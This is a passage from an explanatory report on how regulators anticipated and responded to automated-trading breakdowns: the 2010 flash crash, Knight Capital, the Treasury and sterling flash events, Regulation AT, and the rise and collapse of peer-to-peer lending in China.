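| Large-trader reporting | April 2010 | Give the biggest traders an identifying number, so that the SEC could get their trades from brokers by the next day | A faster inquiry, but the same crash |

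These were sensible responses to specific complaints about fast trading, and Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the SEC was still pursuing three of them after the crash. None of them resolved the question about phantom liquidity, on which the SEC had taken comments until 21 April, fifteen days before the crash.

The next day the GAO, Congress's auditor, published *Financial Regulation* (2010), about the effort by the SEC and the CFTC to bring their rules closer together. At the Treasury's request, the two agencies had written a joint report in October 2009 that covered eight areas and made recommendations in seven. Six months later, Congress had not passed any of the changes that needed a law, and the agencies were still planning the ones they could make themselves, most of them without firm timelines. The GAO concluded that the agencies had no clear goals for the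 work and no requirement to report on progress.

The main new body the agencies planned was a joint advisory committee on issues that affect both securities and futures. They expected it to be running by early summer and announced it on 11 May, five days after the crash.

The GAO was concerned that similar products faced different rules, and did not predict a crash. Its examples were mostly about margin deposits and definitions of investors, though it did list differences in market structure among the matters that the agencies might not have fully addressed. In 1988 the Brady commission had already wanted one agency to coordinate such matters. The GAO closed its recommendation to the CFTC only after July 2026, when officials produced a spreadsheet of harmonisation work planned up to December 2028.

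### What happened on 6 May

Share prices had been drifting down all day. Investors were worried about Greece's debts, and Britain was holding an election. By 2:00 p.m. in New York the Dow had lost 161 points, or about 1.5%, according to Senate testimony two weeks later by Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chairman. The staffs of the SEC and CFTC later found that the total value of waiting buy orders for the main share-index future had also fallen, from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30.

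Their joint report, finished on 30 September, is the fullest official account of what happened next. It centres on the E-mini, an electronically traded S&P 500 futures contract worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects the joint report with the earlier findings.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect a large holding of shares against further falls. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* cited a Reuters report that the seller was Waddell & Reed. The company used a program set only to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale at least as large in which its traders and programs took account of price and time as well as volume. Because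 of this, the first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May.

HFT firms, which held just sixteen of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that day, were among the first buyers. By 2:41 they had built up about 3,300 contracts between them, more than they liked to hold, and they began to sell. Arbitrageurs were also buying E-minis and selling shares or exchange-traded funds against them, so the fall spread to the share market. With few long-term buyers around, the HFT firms increasingly traded with each other, which the staff compared to a game of hot potato. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13 they bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but finished with only about 200 more than they had started with.

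Fast traders passing contracts among themselves mattered because the selling program based its sales on trading volume. Suppose that other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute and the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If long-term investors buy the program's contracts and keep them, volume settles at just under 22,000 and the program sells about 2,000 a minute. If fast traders instead pass the contracts around so that each one trades six times, the 1,800 contracts the program sells in the first minute produce 10,800 trades and bring volume to 30,800. The program then sells about 2,800 contracts in the next minute and 3,300 in the one after that, eventually reaching about 3,900 a minute. That is twice as many as before, although there are no new buyers.

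If each contract trades k times, total volume is the ordinary volume divided by 1 − 0.09k, which grows without limit as k approaches about 11. The example is invented and simplified, but it shows the flaw in the instruction. Heavy volume usually means that a seller can find buyers easily, but that afternoon it did not.

By 2:45:28 fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders were left in the E-mini market, less than 1% of that morning's level. The price had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The exchange's stop logic safeguard then halted trading for five seconds. It is triggered when the next trades would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points in either direction. During the pause traders can send, change or cancel orders, but nothing executes, and an auction sets the price when trading restarts. When the market reopened at 2:45:33 the price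 steadied and then rose. The program kept selling until about 2:51, as the market recovered.

Individual shares had no such pause. The market-wide circuit breakers introduced after the 1987 crash did not trigger, because by 2010 they required a 10% fall in the Dow, and after 2:30 p.m. a fall of that size no longer stopped trading. Many firms had programmed their own systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that someone could check whether the data were right. Some firms resumed but offered much worse prices, and others stayed out. Brokers who normally filled small investors' orders themselves started sending them to the exchanges, where hardly anybody was buying.

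Many of these were stop-loss orders, which are instructions to a broker to sell at whatever price is available once a share falls below a certain level. The owner of a $40 share who had set that level at $36 would normally expect to get a little under $36. On 6 May the only bid left might be a stub quote, a price of about a cent that a market maker posts to meet its obligation to quote and never expects to trade at. Some shares traded at a penny, and others at $100,000.

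Between 2:40 and 3:00 investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body cancelled these trades that evening. They chose the crude 60% line after the event. An investor who sold the $40 share for $15 got it back, while one who sold it for $17 had to accept the loss. Traders could not know in advance which trades would stand, which gave them another reason to stay out of the market. Even so, the damage was narrow, as more than 98% of the shares traded in those twenty minutes sold within 10% of their earlier price, and most prices had nearly recovered by 3:08.

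### Competing explanations

News reports reduced the findings to one cause. In *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, Rooney (2010) reported on CNNMoney that a large investor's software had set off the crash. But Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded from the same findings in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected strongly, arguing that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. More than half of the seller's contracts traded while the market was rising. The seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the last three and a half minutes before the bottom, when the market fell fastest. CME Group added that the program was designed to adapt to liquidity because it followed volume. In a letter to the SEC, it insisted that its markets had "functioned properly", with more than 8,300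 accounts active in the hour around the crash.

The figures are probably right, but the first one proves little because gross volume counts the same contract each time fast traders pass it on. The more relevant number is how many contracts someone had to buy and keep. On the staff's count, long-term sellers as a group sold over 80,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes to 2:45, while long-term buyers took only about 50,000. The program alone sold 35,000. The 5% figure is harder to reconcile with the official account. It may partly reflect the program's rule, because a seller who takes 9% of the previous minute's volume will have a smaller share of the current minute's if volume is doubling. Even so, it suggests that by the end other people's selling was causing most of the damage. CME Group also had an interest in defending its customer and its market, though its point about the pause seems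 correct, and it urged supervisors to require something similar for shares.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, is the most careful study of what HFT firms did. They used CFTC records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the accounts on both sides. Based on the first three days, they classified accounts that traded a lot but never built up a large position as intermediaries, and the most active of these as high-frequency traders. They then compared how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second, before and during the crash.

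On ordinary days, the HFT firms tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell, and they kept doing so when prices collapsed on 6 May. The slower market makers changed their behaviour that day. All the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell. In a summary on the London School of Economics blog, the same economists conclude that HFT firms "are not simply the electronic version of traditional market makers".

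Their work supports the official account but is not really independent of it. All four economists had worked for the CFTC or under contract to it, and the joint report's description of the futures market drew on an early version of their paper.

Other researchers disagreed about how much to blame the seller. A market order takes the best price available, while a limit order states a price and may wait for somebody to accept it. The data company Nanex argued that the mutual fund company had sent only limit orders that waited, which would make it hard to blame for pushing the price down. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half were market orders. They also found that the usual link between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 fund may have broken during the crash, as the link between Chicago and New York did in 1987.

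In April 2015, five years after the crash, the US Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with fraud and with manipulating the E-mini market, including on 6 May 2010. The method was a form of spoofing called layering. A program placed several large sell orders just above the market price and kept moving them as the price moved, so that they looked like heavy selling but almost never traded. If other traders lowered their prices in response, Sarao could sell before the price fell, buy back more cheaply and cancel the false orders.

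According to the CFTC's parallel civil case, Sarao ran the program for more than two hours before the crash, displaying up to about $200 million of orders, at times more than a fifth of all sell orders in the E-mini market. The program altered these orders over 19,000 times. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

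Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he spoofed the market, but not that the spoofing caused the crash. His false sell orders probably made buyers more nervous on an afternoon when there were already too few of them. But he switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he used similar methods on many other days without a crash. The mutual fund company's sale was much larger, and its orders were real. The spoofing most likely made the existing shortage of buyers somewhat worse.

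The case is more damaging as a test of supervision. The SEC had described spoofing in its January release, and the Chicago exchange had been questioning Sarao's cancelled orders since 2009, yet the joint report did not mention him. Trade records, like those Kirilenko and colleagues used, cannot reveal a spoofer whose orders never trade. Investigators also needed order records, and an outsider who had studied those helped lead them to Sarao.

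### What fast trading did for ordinary investors

Supervisors who worried about HFT in early 2010 also had good evidence that trading had become cheaper. The SEC cited a new study by Chordia, Roll and Subrahmanyam of shares listed in New York. It found that the effective spread on small trades, roughly what an investor loses by buying and immediately selling, fell from 10.2 cents a share in 1993–2000 to 2.2 cents in 2001–2008. On 1,000 shares, that is a saving of $80. HFT does not explain all of it, because part of the gain came from a 2001 change that let prices move in single cents.

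Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld came closer to isolating the effect of automated trading in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011). In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange automated its quotes for some shares before others, which made those shares easier for programs to trade. Comparing the two groups, they found that more trading by programs led to narrower spreads, especially for large companies. The study covered automated trading in general, and HFT is only one kind, but most later research on ordinary days has reached similar conclusions.

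These findings make the SEC's caution look more reasonable. If the SEC had imposed its one-second minimum duration on orders before May, a market maker with a bid at $20.00 would have had to leave it there while faster traders learned that the share was worth $19.95. The firm would have protected itself by bidding less, and ordinary investors would have paid for that every day. The SEC would have imposed this considerable cost on the basis of a question that nobody had yet answered.

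But evidence about average days could not answer the SEC's question about stress. The same study also found that the average number of shares quoted at the best price had fallen from 11,130 to 2,797. A small investor would hardly notice this, but a seller with $4 billion to sell would move the price further to find enough buyers. Smaller quotes do not prove that a market is fragile, since traders can replace them quickly, but the SEC needed to know whether traders would do so in a panic.

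Later research by Brogaard and colleagues found that HFT firms, on average, traded against extreme price movements on Nasdaq and so dampened them. But when several shares moved sharply at once, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied. This exception is serious because many shares move together in a crash.

The SEC's description of vanishing liquidity fits what happened to individual shares, where some firms switched off their systems, but not what happened in the futures market. There, the HFT firms stayed and traded more than ever, but would not hold what they bought. An official watching only for firms to leave or volume to fall would have seen nothing wrong in the E-mini until the last few minutes.

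### The five questions

The SEC had partly foreseen the fall in the whole market, but not the absurd prices in individual shares.

| Question | Too few buyers across the market | Absurd prices in single shares |
|---|---|---|
| Did supervisors notice the technology? | Yes, by 2009 | Yes, by 2009 |
| Did they name the way it could do harm? | Partly, as a question in January 2010 | No |
| Did they have data to watch it? | The CFTC had futures trades by account, but used them only afterwards | No; the SEC could not readily tell who was trading |
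| Did they act before the harm? | No; the pending proposals dealt with other problems | No |
| Would the action have limited it? | No, though the futures exchange's own five-second pause did | No |
| Lead time | Sixteen weeks at most | None |

The SEC's concept release of 14 January came sixteen weeks before the crash, but it counts as a warning only if a question can be treated as one. Sixteen weeks was too little time for the SEC to collect comments, decide whether HFT firms should have a duty to keep quoting, and write a rule. Introducing a pause for single shares was a much smaller job, because it did not require anyone to decide whether HFT was good or bad, and the futures exchange already had a working example. Once the crash had shown the need, exchanges and the SEC had the first such pauses running within six weeks.

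## New trading rules and new breakdowns, 2010 to 2020

Between June 2010 and November 2014 the SEC approved six measures to make automated share trading safer. It had proposed one of them, the market access rule, before the flash crash of May 2010, and the other five responded to the crash or to the computer failures that followed it. Automated markets kept breaking down. A broker's software went out of control in 2012, US government bond prices jumped for no clear reason in 2014, exchange-traded funds sold for far less than they were worth one morning in 2015, and the pound fell sharply around midnight in 2016. Supervisors had studied the flash crash in great detail, so these four cases are a fair test of whether studying one shock helps to anticipate the next.

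### What the SEC changed

| Measure | Approved | In force | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-share pauses | June 2010 | June 2010 for the largest companies, 2011 for the rest | Stop trading in a share for five minutes after a very fast move, 10% in five minutes for large companies |
| Ban on stub quotes | November 2010 | December 2010 | Makes market makers keep their quotes within a set distance of the best price |
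| Market access rule | November 2010 | July to November 2011 | Makes brokers put automatic risk controls on the orders they send to exchanges |
| Price bands | May 2012 | From April 2013 | Block trades too far from a share's recent average price |
| Consolidated audit trail | July 2012, after a proposal in May 2010 | First broker reports in June 2020 | Records every order, cancellation and trade in shares and share options |
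| Regulation SCI | November 2014 | November 2015 | Sets binding standards for the computers of exchanges and other important venues |

The single-share pauses began only after somebody had traded at a bad price. Price bands, introduced under the "limit up-limit down" (LULD) plan, block such trades, and with them in place nobody could have sold a $40 share for $15 on 6 May 2010. Computers average a share's price over the previous five minutes and allow trading only within a band around that average. For large companies the band is 5% either way, and it doubles for the first fifteen minutes of the day and the last twenty-five, according to the SEC's notice on the plan. A share that has averaged $40 can therefore trade between $38 and $42, or between $36 and $44 near the open and close. If the market stays stuck at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in the share pauses for five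 minutes. According to the NYSE's *LULD Plan*, the pause allows for price moves that have a real cause.

The audit trail took far longer. The SEC proposed it twenty days after the flash crash because nobody could quickly work out who had traded what. The 2012 rule only required the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to write a plan, which the SEC approved in November 2016. These bodies missed their first deadline a year later and replaced their contractor in 2019. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the proposal, and full customer details followed only in 2024. The trail still leaves out futures, so it would not contain the sale of 75,000 E-minis at the centre of the flash crash or Navinder Sarao's false orders.

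### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million in one morning after a technician updated only seven of its eight servers. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault back nine years.

Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones for different exchanges. An old function called Power Peg sent these smaller orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When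 the market opened on 1 August, the switch started Power Peg on that server, with no counter to stop it.

Over the next 45 minutes the router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The prices of 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight did more than half of the trading in them. Knight's own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and the company needed a bailout and then merged with a rival.

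The market access rule covered this kind of failure. It had fully applied to Knight for eight months, and it required controls to stop erroneous orders and orders beyond the firm's financial limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. At the morning's average pace, the account would have exceeded it in about a second. Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

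Knight had itself commissioned a paper, *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, that warned against brokers giving electronic traders access to the market without adequate controls and backed the SEC's proposed rule. But the paper was concerned with poorly capitalised brokers lending their name to customers, so Knight could easily have assumed that the problem was somebody else's. When it announced the $12 million penalty, the first under the rule, the SEC (2013) found that Knight had mostly used its reviews to list its existing controls and check that they ran as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

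The other fixes would have done little. The single-share pauses were triggered by a large price move within five minutes, and a price can drift for 45 minutes without moving that much in any five. Regulation SCI, which the SEC proposed seven months later, would not have applied to brokers in general, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* points out.

The SEC had foreseen the problem and written a suitable rule in time, but the rule did not prevent the loss. It relied on the firm to review its own controls and on its chief executive to certify them. It may well have prevented similar accidents at firms that took it more seriously.

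### US government bonds, 15 October 2014

The US Treasury market is the deepest government bond market in the world. A bond's yield is the return a buyer earns at the current price, so yields fall when prices rise. Between 9:33 and 9:45 on the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year Treasury bond fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. Its price rose about 1.4% and fell back, a small move for a share but a very unusual one for this bond without any news. Over the whole day, the yield ranged over 0.37 points. Only three days since 1998 had seen a wider range, all after major policy announcements.

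Staff from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed, the SEC and the CFTC spent nine months on *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015) and found no single cause for that day's sharp price moves. Weak retail sales figures came out an hour before the sharpest move but were not weak enough to explain it. Firms trading with their own money at high speed accounted for more than half of the volume. They kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered much smaller quantities. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices and for a time offered almost no bonds for sale. Trading never stopped, and volume reached a record.

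This looks much like the E-mini market in 2010, where fast traders also stayed and traded heavily without absorbing much. Yet none of the SEC's fixes applied, because they covered shares. The electronic platforms for Treasury bonds had no circuit breakers, and the SEC's rules for alternative trading systems did not cover them. Treasury futures had automatic pauses, but these respond to sudden jumps. Massad (2016), then chairman of the CFTC, explained in a speech that the price had moved too smoothly to trigger them.

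Supervisors' data were nearly as inadequate as the rules. The CFTC received every futures trade daily, with the trader identified, but had no equivalent data for the bonds themselves, and the five agencies' staff described their own evidence as an incomplete snapshot. Only after the event, they identified the important trade-off that better liquidity on ordinary days may come with rare but severe breakdowns.

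CFTC staff then checked other futures markets for moves of similar size. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016), corn futures had averaged more than five such moves a year over five years, and crude oil futures had more than 35 in 2015 alone. These markets probably recover from such moves routinely, and supervisors had probably also been missing them.

### Exchange-traded funds, 24 August 2015

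Arbitrage keeps the price of an exchange-traded fund close to the value of its basket of shares, but only if traders know what the basket is worth. On Monday 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in Asian markets, many traders did not know.

According to the SEC staff summary reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 opened 5.2% below Friday's close, was down 7.8% by 9:35 and had regained its opening price by 9:40. The New York Stock Exchange, which opened some shares partly by hand on volatile days, had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there by 9:35. Sell orders surged, while the quantities on offer in exchange-traded products (these funds and similar securities) were more than 90% below normal. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

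The price bands worked as designed, but the design delayed some price recoveries. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 pauses that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. About 60% of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows, as Nadig (2015) noted in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*. Suppose a fund's basket is worth $50, but heavy selling has pushed the fund's average price over five minutes down to $35. With the doubled band of 10% for large securities, nobody may pay more than $38.50, so a buyer who knows the fund is worth $50 has to wait for a pause and a reopening before paying more. A small investor whose stop-loss order sold at $35 has received $15 a share less than the basket was worth.

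The exchanges also had no common procedure for reopening after a pause, which the ICI, the fund industry's trade body, thought might have added to the volatility. The exchanges and the SEC later amended the plan so that a pause lasts until the share's main exchange has reopened it, as described in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Fifteenth Amendment* (2017). The change came too late for investors who had sold at bad prices. Business Recorder reported that they had 30 minutes to ask an exchange to cancel a trade and no recourse after that.

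The market-wide circuit breaker, a descendant of the one adopted after 1987, did not trigger. Since 2013 it has stopped all share trading for fifteen minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%. But the index uses prices from each share's main exchange, and a share that has not yet opened there counts at Friday's price. As a result, the index bottomed out at 5.2% below Friday's close, while at live prices the basket was down 8%. It is unclear whether a halt would have helped, since prices recovered within minutes, but the SEC had tied the safeguard to an index that understated the fall it was meant to catch. The circuit breaker did work as intended in March 2020, when pandemic news set it off on four days.

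The SEC asked for public comments on exchange-traded products in June 2015, about ten weeks before the event. Themis Trading, a brokerage, noted that the SEC had also asked for comments on share trading just before the flash crash.

### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar and then recovered most of the loss. According to Massad, the first 6% took about thirty seconds. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018), a study published by the FCA, puts the whole episode at 21 minutes.

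The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), attributed the pound's sudden fall to a combination of causes. London and New York were closed, so few sterling dealers were at work. Banks that had sold options on the pound needed to sell more pounds as it fell, to limit their losses. Portfolio insurers had sold into a falling market for a very similar reason in 1987. Stop-loss orders may have added to the selling.

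Automatic pauses had helped in 2010 but probably made things worse this time. The futures exchange halted trading in the pound. Some firms in the currency market set their prices from the futures market and from one main electronic platform, which was running out of orders. When they lost both sources they withdrew too, according to the BIS report's summary, which Trading Game quotes. The 2010 pause was in the E-mini, where traders set the price of American shares. Pound futures are a small part of a market that trades on many platforms, so pausing them removed price information while selling continued elsewhere.

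No consolidated record of currency deals exists, so Schroeder and colleagues used reports of related derivatives, mostly agreements to exchange currency at a later date, which firms must file under European rules written after the 2008 financial crisis. The dealers' trading volume dropped to less than 1% of its usual level, and the cost of buying and immediately selling rose about sixtyfold. Deals between dealers, which they normally use to pass on the risk of clients' trades, fell from 61% of transactions to 2%. Hedge funds and asset managers stepped in to buy, but at low prices.

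The American fixes did not apply, since the SEC's rules cover shares and the CFTC does not oversee spot currency trading. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner, had warned in 2015 that uncoordinated regulation was draining liquidity from markets, and he repeated the point four days after sterling's fall, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Commissioner Giancarlo Sounds the Alarm Again on Flash Crashes*. The dealers' retreat fits that warning, but the study attributes the retreat to the collapse of trading between dealers and did not test whether regulation was to blame, so the warning was at best a partial prediction. Traders suffered no significant losses, according to BBC News' *No single factor behind sterling flash crash, BIS says*. The yen had a similar episode in 2019.

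### Regulation AT

The CFTC spent seven years deciding whether to write its own rule for automated trading. The flash crash and Knight prompted it to publish a concept release in 2013 with more than 120 questions, according to Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation AT, which would require trading firms, the brokers that clear their trades and the exchanges to apply risk controls, such as maximum order sizes and "kill switches" that shut down a faulty program. Firms trading for themselves through a direct electronic connection would have to register and keep their trading programs' source code where the CFTC could inspect it.

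Massad, the rule's main defender, argued that many firms already had such controls and that the rule would make them the minimum for every firm. On the evening after Britain's vote to leave the European Union, the ten most active firms did about 60% of the trading in pound futures. Massad said that without registration, the CFTC could not be sure that firms of this size followed basic precautions.

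Opponents thought the rule too detailed and too expensive. Giancarlo said in a statement published by the CFTC that the rule's costs would fall hardest on smaller firms and that it was unclear whether futures markets would be safer. Industry groups objected to three layers of controls, and in November 2016 the CFTC cut them to two and limited registration to firms that traded heavily.

The fiercest argument was over access to the code. Under the first version, CFTC staff could ask for it without the commissioners' approval. The revised version required a vote, followed by either a subpoena or a "special call", a formal demand for records. Massad pointed out that this was stricter than the usual practice of letting staff inspect any records a registered firm has to keep. Giancarlo (2016) answered in a dissent that the owner would have a chance to contest a subpoena but not a special call.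 Giancarlo also doubted that the CFTC could keep the code safe, citing the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency, and predicted that foreign governments would demand the same access.

Giancarlo was right that both routes needed a vote, so avoiding a subpoena would save little time. It is also doubtful that the code would have revealed much. Knight's new program was sound, and the fault came from an old program still running on one server. An inspector reading the code Knight believed it was using might have found nothing wrong.

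Massad left in early 2017 and Giancarlo took over as chairman. The rule went no further, and in June 2020, under Giancarlo's successor, the CFTC withdrew it by three votes to two. The withdrawal notice, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2020), dropped both the extra registration and access to source code without a subpoena. The CFTC proposed three principles in the rule's place and adopted them that December. They require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, put risk controls on electronic orders, and tell the CFTC promptly about serious disruptions.

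The principles came out of long discussions with the industry, as the futures trade body FIA said in *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). Behnam (2020), the only commissioner who voted against proposing them, quoted a consultant's remark that a trader or technology will sometimes fail, and that what matters is structures that limit the damage.

The principles are easier to keep up to date than a list of required controls, but they leave the CFTC dependent on the exchanges, which earn their money from the firms they are supposed to restrain. The CFTC already had good data on futures trading, but it gave up direct authority over some of the biggest traders. It probably could have kept at least part of that authority if it had dropped the demand for source code in 2015.

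### The SEC's unfinished review

In a December 2013 speech, SEC commissioner Michael Piwowar complained that the agency had "effectively abandoned" its 2010 concept release on share trading, which had asked about phantom liquidity (Flanagan 2014, *Equity Market Structure Review Takes Shape*). His complaint was largely fair. By then the SEC had dealt with absurd prices, stub quotes and careless brokers, but it had not decided whether high-frequency traders should have a duty to keep quoting in a crisis.

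In June 2014 the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, told staff to draft a rule against disruptive trading in the short periods when liquidity is most fragile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). The staff were still working on the rule nearly two years later, and the SEC had not proposed it by 2020. In March 2015 the SEC proposed bringing more high-speed firms under the brokers' self-regulatory body, but it did not adopt a final rule until August 2023.

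In 2018 Congress ordered the SEC's staff to report on the benefits and risks of algorithmic trading. The resulting *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that such trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some kinds may worsen periods of stress. Academic researchers had reported much the same for years. The audit trail might have allowed a more precise answer, but brokers had only just started reporting to it.

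SEC staff also could not follow a firm's trading from shares or bonds into futures. Barnes points out in *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* that the staff described futures trading in Chicago as central to share prices but did not discuss joint supervision of the two markets. After buying another trading company in 2018, the owner of the Chicago exchanges could see most trading in both Treasury bonds and Treasury futures, but no supervisor could.

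### The five questions

| Question | Knight, 2012 | Treasury bonds, 2014 | Exchange-traded funds, 2015 | Sterling, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did supervisors notice the technology? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did they name the way it could do harm? | Yes, in January 2010 | Not for this market | At most as a request for comments | Only in general terms |
| Did they have data to watch it? | No; the controls were inside the firm | For futures, not for the bonds | Yes, though the analysis took four months | For futures, not for currency deals |
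| Did they act before the harm? | Yes, with a binding rule | No | Yes, with price bands and a market-wide breaker | No |
| Would the action have limited it? | Yes, if Knight had complied | No | Partly; the bands also slowed the recovery | No; the futures exchange's own halt probably made it worse |
| Lead time | About two and a half years | None | Ten weeks at most | None for the selling by option dealers |

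The lead time for Knight starts with the SEC's proposal of the market access rule. The SEC took ten months to adopt the rule and gave firms about another year to comply. That still left eight months before Knight's breakdown when an examiner could have asked the firm to show that its $2 million limit would stop an order.

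## Fintech lending, 2005 to 2023

Supervisors already watched share trading closely when computers took it over, but online lending began with small firms that few officials had reason to notice. Zopa opened in Britain in 2005 as the first peer-to-peer lender, a website where members of the public lend to each other, and LendingClub followed in the United States a year later. By 2015 platforms were arranging about $100 billion of new loans a year in China, $34 billion in the United States and $4 billion in Britain. These figures are from *FinTech credit* (2017), a report by the Financial Stability Board and the Committee on the Global Financial System, a group of central bankers. The report used academic surveys because few governments collected their own figures.

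### How a lending platform works

A bank lends out its depositors' money and bears the loss when a borrower fails to repay. A peer-to-peer platform only arranges the loan. The borrower applies online, and the platform checks the application and gives it a credit grade. Investors then choose loans, or let the platform spread their money over many. Each investor has a contract with the borrower, and the platform collects the repayments and passes them on. If the borrower defaults, the investors lose the money.

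Platform lending has advantages. LendingClub's running costs were less than 2% of its outstanding loans, compared with about 6% at the largest American lenders. In a British survey, 79% of platform borrowers had tried to get a bank loan, but only 22% had received an offer. In the basic model, investors cannot take their money out before the loan ends, so a platform does not face the sudden withdrawals that can bring down a bank.

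Many platforms moved away from the basic model. In China, some guaranteed investors' returns, and one of the largest paid a flat 12% however risky the loans were. A British platform let investors withdraw at any time from loans that ran for up to five years, as long as new money was coming in. These promises made the platforms look like banks to their customers, but they did not have to hold as much capital as banks.

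Platforms earn most of their money from fees, often a charge for each loan they arrange. Suppose 100 people each apply for a £10,000 loan, ten of them will never repay, and the platform earns £300 per loan. Checking every applicant, at £20 each, would catch all ten and save investors £100,000. But the platform would spend £2,000 on the checks and lose £3,000 in fees, so it is £5,000 better off skipping them. If it had to bear even a tenth of the losses, skipping the checks would cost it £10,000, and it would have good reason to run them.

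*FinTech credit* compared this problem to the mortgage lenders that sold on their loans before the 2008 crisis, and noted two incentives that counter it. Some platforms earn part of their fees by collecting repayments, so they benefit when borrowers repay, and a platform that loses its investors' money will struggle to find new investors. But reputation takes time to have an effect, and it does not deter owners who plan to take the money and leave.

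### China: late rules for a very large market

Lending platforms spread quickly in China from 2012, when the government encouraged them to lend to small businesses, according to the South China Morning Post. The banking regulator counted more than 3,600 operating in November 2015 (Caixin, 2019), and later official estimates of the peak ranged from about 5,000 to as many as 6,000. *FinTech credit*, which drew on surveys, lists 356 platforms for China. It warned that the Chinese surveys had missed a lot, but with an undercount this large, international officials had only a rough idea of the world's largest market.

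Ezubao, founded in 2014, claimed to arrange loans to small businesses. It stopped operating in December 2015, and police found that most of its investment products were fake. It was a Ponzi scheme that paid earlier investors with later investors' money. More than 900,000 people lost $7.6 billion.

The central bank and nine ministries had issued general guidelines that July, but detailed rules came only in August 2016, eight months after Ezubao stopped operating. The rules limited platforms to introducing borrowers to lenders. Platforms could no longer guarantee returns, handle investors' money themselves or split long loans into short ones, and they had to keep clients' funds at a bank. One person could borrow at most 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, from any one platform.

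These were good rules, and they might have prevented much of the damage if they had been introduced in 2012. By 2016 many investors had joined because of the guarantees, and some probably still expected the platform to cover their losses. Outstanding loans kept growing until late 2017, when they peaked at 1.3 trillion yuan.

In the summer of 2018, China's peer-to-peer lending platforms began to fail in large numbers, and investors who had lost money went to Beijing to protest. In November 2020 an official of the banking regulator said that the number of borrowers and total loans had fallen for 28 months in a row (Caixin 2020), so the decline began around July 2018. More than 2,000 platforms failed between early 2016 and late 2019, and by October 2019 only 427 were left. None remained by mid-November 2020, according to Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020).

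In August 2020, failed Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms still owed investors more than 800 billion yuan (about $115 billion), equal to more than half of the loans outstanding at the peak. Police had recovered about a tenth of that by February 2021, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021).

It is hard to tell how many of these platforms were frauds and how many were ordinary lenders that collapsed when frightened investors stopped putting in new money. A research brief from HKUST IEMS, a Hong Kong university institute, describes frequent frauds and failures that gradually destroyed investors' confidence. The crackdown probably also hastened some failures by banning promises that had kept investors lending.

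### Britain: Lendy's authorisation and failure

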